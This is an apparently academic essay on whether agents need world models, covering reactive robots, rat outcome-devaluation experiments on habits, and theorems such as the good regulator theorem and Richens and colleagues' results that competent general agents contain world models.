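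A model whose preferences rarely form cycles may still have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a single model's choices can reflect several orderings, each of them transitive. Pooling these orderings sometimes produces cycles that none of them contains. It can also make a model's preferences look stable when they differ considerably from one conversation to another.

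## Representing the environment and the consequences of actions

A system can use a ranking of outcomes to choose an action only if it also has information about which actions lead to which outcomes. A world model in the sense used so far provides this information, but Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use the term for very different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Some of these could not help a system choose an action.

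### Four kinds of model

The maintenance robot might have any of the following:

| What the robot has | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the current state | How are things now? | The belt is broken and the engineer is in her room. |
| Passive prediction | What will happen next? | The machine will overheat this afternoon. |
| Action-conditioned prediction | What would happen if I did this? | If I fit a new belt, the machine will probably run. |
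| Causal model | What would happen if the environment changed? | If someone installed a stronger motor, a new belt would snap. |

Let h be the history of what the robot has observed and done, s the current state, s′ the next state and a an action. A record gives P(s | h), the probability of each possible current state. A passive prediction gives P(s′ | h), and an action-conditioned prediction gives P(s′ | s, a) for each action. A causal model also gives what P(s′ | s, a) would be if some part of the environment worked differently. A policy maps h and a goal to an action, so it gives none of these probabilities.

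Passive prediction can mislead a system that has to act. Suppose engineers always put on ear defenders just before they start a machine. A robot that has watched them can predict noise when it sees them put on ear defenders, but it would be wrong to infer that putting some on itself would start the machine. It could find this out by putting some on and observing that the machine doesn't start.

Action-conditioned prediction has a different weakness. If the robot has learned by trial what each button does, it can predict the effect of pressing any of them in the workshop as it stands, but if an electrician swaps two wires, it has to learn the buttons again. A robot with a causal model of how the buttons, wires and motors connect could work out what each button now does as soon as it knew about the swap.

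The third requirement is a record of the environment, and the fourth is action-conditioned prediction. The result of an action usually depends on the current state, so a system needs a record of that state to make useful predictions about its actions. The third requirement therefore adds little to the fourth. But a system can meet the third without meeting the fourth, as a model-based reflex agent does when it keeps a record but predicts nothing. Adlam and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks where it has been so that it doesn't clean the same spot twice.

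An agent can meet either requirement without a causal model. Someone can know that turning the key starts the car, and act on this, without any idea of what would happen if a mechanic removed the fuel pump. No agent has predictions about everything it could do, so a reasonable version of the fourth requirement is that an agent represents some of the consequences of the options it chooses between.

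### Counterfactual models as the essence of agency

The fourth requirement is central to *Agency as a functional kind*, which treats counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essence of agency. To make such models, an agent must at least be able to predict what would follow from different actions (action-conditioned prediction).

The article calls the ability to make these models "super-explanatory", a term for a property that explains why the members of a kind have so much else in common. Gold's atomic number, for example, explains its density, its colour and how well it conducts electricity. The article also calls agency a functional kind, which means that agents share a way of working but need not be made of the same material. The definition therefore covers both natural and artificial agents.

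The proposal is plausible for people. The capacity to model the outcomes of actions explains how someone can reject a bad option without trying it, change plans as soon as their goal changes, and notice when an action has not had the expected result. But there is no agreement about which things are agents, whereas chemists could look for the essence of gold because they already agreed about which samples were gold. If bacteria are agents and cannot model the outcomes of alternative actions, something simpler must explain what they have in common with people.

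The definition also refers to the agent's "actions", which makes it circular if only agents can perform actions. If any output counts as an action, a chess program that compares the results of possible moves is an agent. This result may be acceptable, since the article describes its definition as deliberately inclusive.

The definition also leaves out goals, without which the maintenance robot had forecasts but nothing to pursue. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) raise a related objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* to theories that perception, action and thought all serve to reduce the mismatch between an animal's expectations and reality. We usually explain why a rat pulls a lever by saying that it believes food will follow and wants food. A theory based only on prediction may leave out the desire for food.

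### The lookup-table objection

One objection to the fourth requirement is that a system could choose well without predicting anything. A table could list every situation the robot might face and the best action in each. The entry for "belt broken, spare belt in stock, engineer at lunch" would be "repair", and the entry for the same situation with no spare belt would be "wait for the engineer". A robot that looked up its actions in this table would behave exactly like one that worked out the consequences of each action, but the table doesn't describe those consequences.

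Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table would be infeasible in any complex setting. If 20 yes-or-no features describe the workshop, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible situations. If the best action also depends on the last ten observations, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A system that chooses well across so many situations must encode general facts, such as that rain makes walking less attractive.

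They also argue that a table is of little use for unfamiliar situations and new goals, because the system can only interpolate, or guess from the nearest entries. Suppose the table tells the robot to push a 100 kg crate gently and a 200 kg crate harder. The robot would then guess that it should push a 300 kg crate harder still, which would be a mistake if the floor gives way under that weight. A system that models the floor could predict the problem.

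*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about how world models might develop:

1. An action that works in one situation will probably work in similar ones.
2. A system can store good responses to only a limited number of situations.
3. In a varied enough environment, many new situations will be too different from all the stored ones.
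4. Evolution or training will therefore favour systems that infer the state of their environment and compute a response to it.

The post accepts that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly. Its conclusion also supports the third requirement, modelling the environment, better than the fourth, modelling the consequences of action. A system that has inferred the state of its environment could calculate a response by a formula, without comparing the results of different actions. The post acknowledges this, and says that the need for a world model follows from its argument in a way that the need for goal-driven search does not.

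These replies show at most that representing consequences is a practical necessity. Whether a table is feasible depends on how much the system can store and how varied its environment is. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, so a table of best moves would fit in a short book, and a player who used it would never lose. If the concept of action required representing consequences, this player would not be acting, however small the game. The point about new goals is also practical, because a goal is new only relative to a particular table, and a larger table could have included it.

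Adlam and colleagues make the stronger claim that any function that reliably selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. This does not follow, because a lookup table can list the best action for each situation without recording how good it is or what the alternatives would have led to. If repairing scores 60, the entry is "repair" whether waiting scores 59 or 0. Richens and colleagues recover much more, deriving a world model from what a competent system does when given many different goals, but this requires additional assumptions.

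A defender of the thesis can still deny that a system with a table is an agent. Adlam and colleagues say that a system that models its environment is much more like what we would normally think of as an agent, though they grant that in non-quantum systems the difference is one of degree. To conclude that a system with a table is not an agent at all, the defender has to argue that an agent's internal workings matter in their own right, since the size of the table is irrelevant to that conclusion.

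### Brooks's robots

An agent can also act without a vast table or a predictive model. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that explicit models get in the way of simple forms of intelligence, and that robots do better to use the world as its own model. For example, a robot can keep sensing a room instead of storing a description of it and planning from that description.

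Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to movement. In an early one, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A later robot, Herbert, was designed to collect empty drinks cans from offices. The part that detected cans drove Herbert up to one but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when anything broke a beam between its fingers, even a can that a person held there, so no part of Herbert needed to predict that reaching would lead to grasping.

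Herbert avoids the problem of size because each of its rules responds to only a few features of the situation. It is therefore evidence that a system can behave sensibly in a cluttered environment without predicting the consequences of its actions. But this approach works only when the sensors can detect whatever matters at the time. A robot built this way could not foresee that a door would lock behind it and so stay out of the room, or remember a can it saw an hour ago and go back for it. Zhu describes a recent revival of interest in predictive models for robots that have to do many different tasks in unfamiliar places, where such limits matter most.

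Brooks wanted to build better robots, not to define agency, so someone who accepts the four requirements can say that Herbert was a useful machine but not an agent. But they cannot defend this by arguing that Herbert's job required a model.

### Testing whether rats predict the results of their actions

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food. Alternatively, reward may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses without representing the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested these explanations against each other in two experiments.

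1. **Training.** Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that did not depend on pressing, on separate days in the first experiment and in alternation with the earned food in the second.
2. **Devaluation.** The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. They did this by making the rats ill after eating.
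3. **Test.** The rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. Feeling ill in general cannot explain the difference, because both groups had an aversion, and later tests found the two aversions comparably strong. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, since it produced nothing. The natural explanation is that they remembered which food came from the lever and combined this with their new dislike of it.

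According to *GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson count behaviour as goal-directed if it meets two criteria. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). The belief criterion corresponds to modelling the consequences of action, and the desire criterion corresponds to representing goals. The experiment does not test whether rats rank several goals.

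A later experiment by Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), reported in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, complicates the interpretation. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, with half the rats learning each order. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected earlier performed the second action less often than the others, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, rats also performed the first action less often if they had tasted the sugar again before the test.

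Balleine and colleagues conclude that a simpler process, in which cues associated with the sugar lose their attraction, influences the action closest to the reward. The earlier action depends on the value rats have learned to give the sugar by consuming it. So a rat that responds less after devaluation has not necessarily predicted the result of its action. The finding for the earlier action is better evidence of prediction, and it suggests that rats may have to taste a food again to discover that they no longer like it.

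### Model-based and model-free control

Computational neuroscientists describe two ways in which a rat could decide whether to press. A model-free learner stores a value Q for pressing. After each press, it moves Q part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose the food is worth 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. After many rewarded presses, Q is close to 1. If the rat then falls ill after eating the food in its cage, Q does not change, because the rat has not pressed the lever. The rat therefore starts the test pressing as often as before. Each unrewarded press lowers Q by a tenth of its current value, to about 0.35 after ten presses, but Q would fall in the same way for a rat in the control group.

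A model-based learner instead computes the value of pressing from its possible outcomes:

value of pressing = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | press) × current value of the outcome

If pressing a lever produces food half the time and the food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.5. If illness lowers the food's value to −1, pressing is worth −0.5 even before the rat presses the lever again. We would expect model-based learners to show the difference that Adams and Dickinson found between their groups.

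However, the model may be very small. A rat could pass the test with only the information that this lever produces that food, which is much less than a world model.

### What longer training does

Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100rewards, but kept pressing about as much as the controls if they had earned 500. Psychologists call this persistent behaviour a habit. The usual explanation is that practice gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to one in which the surroundings trigger the response directly.

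Habit formation depends on more than the number of rewards. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between its performance and its rewards. A well-trained rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it seldom finds out what happens when it doesn't press. As evidence, he noted that even limited training can produce habits if pressing faster does little to increase the rate of reward.

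Other results suggest that the conditions of training matter. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon lost this sensitivity when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) pressed a lever for alcohol and were still sensitive as a group after at least 100 sessions, though individuals varied. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, reports that many studies have found no habits even after extensive training.

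The effect has been much harder to produce in people, so the description of it in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans is too optimistic about humans. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat one of them until they were full. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation, including two attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. In one of the other three, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes.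 Students who had practised 33 times with each signal did not show stronger habits than those who had practised twice.

Two later attempts to replicate Tricomi's result also failed, but in both, most people barely changed their behaviour after eating one of the snacks, however long they had trained. The experimenters suggested that a single day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then told them that one of the two would now lose them money. Of the students who had trained for three days, 40 out of 52 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 out of 55 who had trained for one day. If anything, longer training seemed to make people more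 sensitive to the change. Those who adjusted less tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two rewards (a correlation of 0.32), so some of them may have misunderstood the announcement.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward. It also found no evidence of habits after three days of training.

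These results don't show that people lack habits, since three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of driving the same route to work. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe experiments in which people gave a practised response when they had to answer quickly, but responded in line with their goals when they had more time. A likely explanation is that people form habits in the laboratory but can usually override them.

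### Is a habitual act the act of an agent?

Psychologists often reserve the word "action" for goal-directed behaviour. Dickinson follows this usage when he writes that the same activity can be "either an action or a habit". This choice of terminology does not settle whether an agent acts when it does something out of habit.

Many things we call habits in everyday life would not count as habits by the devaluation test. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives the example of people who see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may be unaware of their reasons, but they run for a purpose, and they would presumably stop if they learned that the bus was out of service. Behaviour can also feel automatic and still be sensitive to its results. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that practice made people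 report that their responses were more automatic, but did not make them less sensitive to changes in the value of the outcome.

The harder cases are those in which behaviour continues after its outcome has lost its value. Suppose someone sets out for the shops on a Saturday and drives to the office by mistake. They had no use for being at the office, and no prediction about getting there explains the turns they took. But the drive did not merely happen to them, since they steered round other cars, stopped at red lights, and would have turned back if they had noticed. It would be odd to say that they stopped acting when they missed the turning for the shops.

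The four requirements do not force us to say this, because they concern the capacities an agent has, not the ones it uses on each occasion. The driver can represent the consequences of going to the office, even though that representation did not control the turn. Something similar may be true of well-trained animals. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) found that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value, but they licked less and checked the food tray less often, so some of their behaviour was still sensitive to the outcome.

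This answer is incomplete, because a knee-jerk reflex also belongs to a system that can predict consequences, and it is not an action. One difference is that the driver can interrupt the habit on noticing the mistake, whereas nobody can stop a knee jerk once the tendon has been tapped. On this view, a habit is an action if the agent could still override it to pursue its goals. This fits the evidence that people override practised responses when they have time. It is less clear whether the view covers a rat after 500 rewards, because the devaluation test shows only that the rat kept pressing and does not test whether it could have stopped.

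A creature with only habits would be a more serious problem for the thesis. It would never predict the results of its actions, but reward would have shaped its behaviour, and it would slowly change what it did if the rewards changed. On Butlin's account, such a creature could have goals and count as an agent if it learned in the right way, but the fourth requirement excludes it. The devaluation experiments cannot settle which view is right, because they show how an animal controls its behaviour, and both sides could agree about that.

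## Theorems linking competence to a world model

Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that any system that is good enough at its job must have a model of its environment, whatever the system is made of. The recent results are much stronger than the early ones.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that controlling a complex system well requires modelling it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, because the brain regulates its owner's chances of survival and so would have to contain models of its surroundings.

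In their theorem, the system is in some state S, such as the weather outside a building, and the regulator takes an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z, such as the temperature indoors. Regulation is successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, so it is zero if the same outcome always occurs and high if many outcomes are about equally likely.

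1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to whichever of these outcomes is more common overall. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always produces the same outcome in a given state.
2. Such a regulator might still pick at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state.

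The simplest of the best regulators is therefore a function from states to actions, and Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. They accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, but say these are all needlessly complex.

This is much less than the title suggests, because a function can have the same value for every input. Suppose a cellar stays at 12°C while its door is shut and takes on the outdoor temperature when the door is open. The best way to keep the temperature constant is to keep the door shut whatever the weather. A door nailed shut does this and satisfies the theorem, but it contains no information about the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes the same objection and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that tells us little about models. It also points out that low entropy is not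 enough for useful regulation, since a thermostat that always heated the room to 350°F would also produce low entropy.

The researcher John Wentworth describes another weakness of the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. A regulator that merely copied the state would count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this notion of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one. In Thobani's view, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

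Wentworth also proves a better version. Suppose the maintenance robot inspects a machine in the morning and learns only at noon whether its job is to repair the machine, order parts or warn the staff. It remembers as little as it can while still making the best possible choice at noon. If the possible jobs are varied enough, any difference in what the robot should believe about the machine will matter for at least one of them. The robot's memory must then correspond exactly to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the machine's possible states after the inspection.

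This result is about representing the environment, but it doesn't show that the robot predicts what its actions would do. It also applies only to systems that choose optimally and waste no memory, which probably excludes every existing animal and robot.

### Adapting to a changed environment

A thermostat controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If somebody wired it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would make a cold room colder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thermostat with an agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings, which would need some way to track which mechanism does what. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a similar claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

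In this setting, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the variables. Someone may change the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, or by tossing a coin to decide whether to fix it. The agent knows what the change was but cannot practise in the new environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest possible expected utility.

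Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has no regret under any such change, its decisions determine a complete causal model of the variables that affect its utility, including which variables cause which others and with what probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and has errors roughly proportional to the regret. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely tuned parameters, such as an environment in which one variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

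The proof works by mixing changes together until the agent's decision flips. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments. One works only if the patient has a certain infection, and the other only if the patient doesn't. A fraction p of patients have the infection. An experimenter infects a randomly chosen fraction q of all patients and tells the doctor what q is. The infected fraction becomes q + (1 − q)p, and a doctor who chooses well will switch treatments when it passes one half. If the switch happens at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. The experimenter could then vaccinate everyone and repeat the procedure to find out how vaccination affects infection. Continuing in this way, the experimenter could reconstruct the whole causal model from the doctor's choices.

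Richens and Everitt give a more realistic example, also about a doctor. The doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem requires success under a huge range of changes to every variable, which no doctor could manage. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can handle fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as labelling an image or estimating a patient's risk, and this limitation matters more for the four requirements. Richens and Everitt think they could remove it, but as it stands the theorem supports the requirement to represent the environment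 more than the one to represent the consequences of action.

### Competence at goals with many steps

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a theorem for agents whose actions change the environment. It concerns how well an agent handles new goals, not new environments.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe each one and get from any one to any other. The agent has at least two actions available, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes.

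The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require the agent to achieve several of these sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also join sequences with "or". For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal joins two sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3.

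The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues measure its competence by a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. An optimal agent has δ = 0, while δ = 1 guarantees nothing. The definition does not specify how the agent works.

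The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Together, these estimates make up a world model. The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.7.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
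| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals with 1,001 steps has the same error bound as a perfect agent on goals with 101 steps. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The agent may know very little about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability, so an estimate of zero would be well within the bound.

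### How the proof works

Suppose we want to know how likely a machine is to run when the maintenance robot fits a new belt and starts it. We cannot look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch its first action. Each attempt is a trial, and it is a success if the machine runs. After each trial the robot has to return the workshop to its original state before trying again. We give the robot this goal, for some number r:

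- either beep first, and then have at most r successes in N trials;
- or flash a light first, and then have more than r successes in N trials.

The goal dictates what the robot does in each trial, so the robot cannot make a trial more likely to succeed. It can only bet on "more than r" or "at most r", and its first action reveals which it chose. A perfect robot bets on the more likely side, which is "more than r" when r is low. As r rises, "at most r" becomes more likely, and at some point the robot switches its bet.

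If the machine runs with probability 0.7 and there are ten trials, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Robot's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Beep |

The robot switches at r = 7. A perfect robot would have switched earlier if the true probability were below about 0.64, and later if it were above about 0.74. So we can infer the probability from its choices to within a range about 0.1 wide, or 1/N. With 100 trials the range would be about ten times narrower. By asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome, we could recover the whole world model.

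Each trial takes two sub-goals, one for starting the machine from the right state and one for the result. The beep or flash adds one more to the total, so ten trials need a goal of depth 21, which is why the table of errors starts there.

An imperfect robot gives less precise answers. With δ = 0.5, it may bet on the less likely side if that side is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the error bound grows with the failure rate.

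The nailed-shut door that satisfied the good regulator theorem is not a counterexample to this one, because it can't respond to different goals. A lookup table for a single goal may contain no information about probabilities, but a table that gave the right first action for all these goals would contain enough to calculate the probabilities. The theorem allows such a table but shows that it would encode a world model.

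### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1, where the formula divides by zero. To find out whether this is only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered agents that are perfect at goals they must achieve with their next step. They proved that one cannot recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

Suppose two buttons each start a machine with probability 0.9. An agent that always presses the left one is acting optimally. It would also be acting optimally if each button worked with probability 0.1, so we cannot infer the probability from its choice. In general, an agent with immediate goals needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Its choices would also be optimal in any environment where all actions have the same effects, regardless of how probable those effects are.

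A system that pursues only immediate goals might have a world model, but its success gives us no reason to think so. If such a system can be an agent, we cannot infer from competence that every agent has a world model.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested whether they could recover a model in practice. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each length, they trained ten agents on different records and averaged the results. They then recovered a model from each agent's choices, using a simpler set of goals in which the agent had to bet on either a run of successes or a run of failures.

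Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Richens and colleagues also measured how deep the goals could be before an agent's average failure rate rose above 0.04. The average error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of this depth.

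Using deeper goals did not always reduce the error. For the agents trained on 500 steps, it was still 0.155 with goals of depth 600. A likely explanation is that these agents had learned an inaccurate model and the method recovered it faithfully.

This explanation is possible because all the agents in the experiment chose their actions by planning with a learned model. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can extract a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. It provides no evidence about whether agents trained without a model develop one. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

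### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A tide table contains enough information to work out the length of the lunar month, but a sailor can use it without knowing that the moon is involved. Similarly, we could calculate the robot's chance of fixing the machine from its beeps and flashes even if no part of the robot represented that chance. By Thobani's standard, the robot would have a model only if it could use the predictions to guide its behaviour, and the theorem does not prove that it can.

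A defender of the four requirements might reasonably infer that any real system that makes all these choices correctly computes the probabilities somewhere, because getting them all right otherwise would be a remarkable coincidence. Like the earlier reply about lookup tables, this inference rests on practical limits of storage and not on the proof.

The theorem takes goals as given, so it gives even less support to the requirements that an agent represent and rank goals. When the robot bets on one side of an either-or goal, it compares how likely the two sides are. Either side would satisfy the goal equally well, so the robot never has to rank one outcome above another. The agent does have to respond correctly to the description of each goal, which may be a way of representing it, but Richens and colleagues assume this ability.

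The goals in the proof are also very strange. "At most seven successes in ten trials" covers 968 different sequences of successes and failures, and the whole either-or goal covers all 1,024. Nobody could set such a goal for a rat or an ant, so we can't say whether most animals meet the assumptions. The proof needs only about one of these goals for each value of r, and Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would probably also work. If they are right, a proof based on more natural tasks would tell us more about animals.

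They also see their result as a new foundation for theories in psychology and neuroscience that take world models for granted. They write that their findings "remove the need to assume agents have world models a priori", because one can instead assume competence, which can be measured. By contrast, the approach behind Savage's theorem fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's choices whether or not the beliefs are true.

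The changed assumption makes it harder to show that all agents have world models, because a toddler who cannot carry out a three-step plan still acts. The theorem supports a claim only about capable and versatile agents, which is narrower than the thesis but much better supported.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results about agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. If such an agent is to keep its regret low across suitable families of tasks, its memory must distinguish situations that call for different predictions. However, these tasks are themselves about predicting the results of actions, so the finding is less surprising than a proof that agents need predictive information to achieve goals.

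### New goals and new environments

An agent can handle every goal in a fixed environment without a full causal model. Suppose a fault in a robot's workshop always makes a lamp light up and a buzzer sound at the same moment. The robot can plan well if it knows how likely the two are to come on together after each action, even if it doesn't know which one triggers the other. The direction of causation matters only if the wiring may change, for instance because somebody removes the lamp.

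Richens and colleagues conclude from examples of this kind that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. They suggest there may be a hierarchy of capabilities that require different amounts of causal knowledge. If so, how detailed a world model an agent needs depends on what it can do, and an agent with modest abilities may need very little detail.

### Randomised agents and partial observation

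The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always observes the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness is a problem because an agent could hedge. If the robot tossed a fair coin to decide whether to beep or flash, it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. A randomised agent with δ = 0.5 may therefore have no model. Cifuentes proves that if δ is below 0.5, the agent must favour the more likely side whenever the difference is large enough, so we can still find the point where its preference switches. However, the guarantee is weaker. For ten trials and a true probability of 0.7, the bound for a perfect agent is about 0.32, compared with 0.145 in the original theorem.

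The result about partial observation is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill in moving around. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there as many times as it needs to, and it can achieve the goal this way without ever knowing that it has. Only the first choice, between beeping and flashing, takes intelligence, and the agent must know which side is more likely to make it well.

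This result depends on describing goals in terms of the true states of the environment. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover in less extreme cases. A time limit might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy. Animals and robots usually have limited time and can pursue only goals whose achievement they can detect, so it is unclear how far the extension applies to them.

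Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, similar to the ones in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the machine again runs with probability 0.7, and we ask the robot to bet on either three successes in a row or a single failure. Their chances are 0.343 and 0.3, so it bets on the successes. If we ask for four successes instead, their chance drops to 0.240, and it bets on the failure. From these two answers we can calculate that the true probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

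With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, which is faster than the general bound in the original theorem. The agent also needs to be competent at far fewer goals. This partly answers the complaint that the proof relies on bizarre tasks, though animals and robots still don't often bet on runs of successes.

### The agent structure problem

Each of these theorems derives at most one part of an agent from its behaviour, and researchers in agent foundations would like to derive the rest. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, the research group where Cifuentes works, describes the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent is probably structured like one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later popularised it and offered a bounty for progress.

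*Agent* sets out the structure the group has in mind: a boundary between the agent and its environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The last three correspond closely to the four requirements. The boundary and the channels are additions, which the theorems above assume by treating the agent and its environment as separate from the start.

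The informal argument for this structure is that a system that reliably pushes the world in some direction across many different environments needs some kind of model. The same actions would help in some of these environments and do harm in others, so the system must find out which environment it is in and act accordingly. Richens and Everitt made a similar argument precise. This reasoning gives much less reason to expect a representation of values. A system that always pushes the world in the same direction could have that direction built into the way it works, as a thermostat arguably does, without a separate part that represents its goal.

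The conjecture includes the word "probably" because of possible exceptions, such as a gigantic lookup table that behaves like an agent. One response is to look for the structure in the system's history as well as inside it, since whatever worked out the table's entries may have been an agent. This version is easier to defend, but it allows a system to behave like an agent without having the structure of one, which the four requirements rule out.

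Nobody has yet stated the conjecture precisely enough to prove it. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a project that tried to do so but was too short to find and prove a theorem. Such a theorem would need definitions of agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure that do not simply build one into the other, and a way to say how likely one is given the other. That likelihood depends on which systems we consider and how we choose among them.

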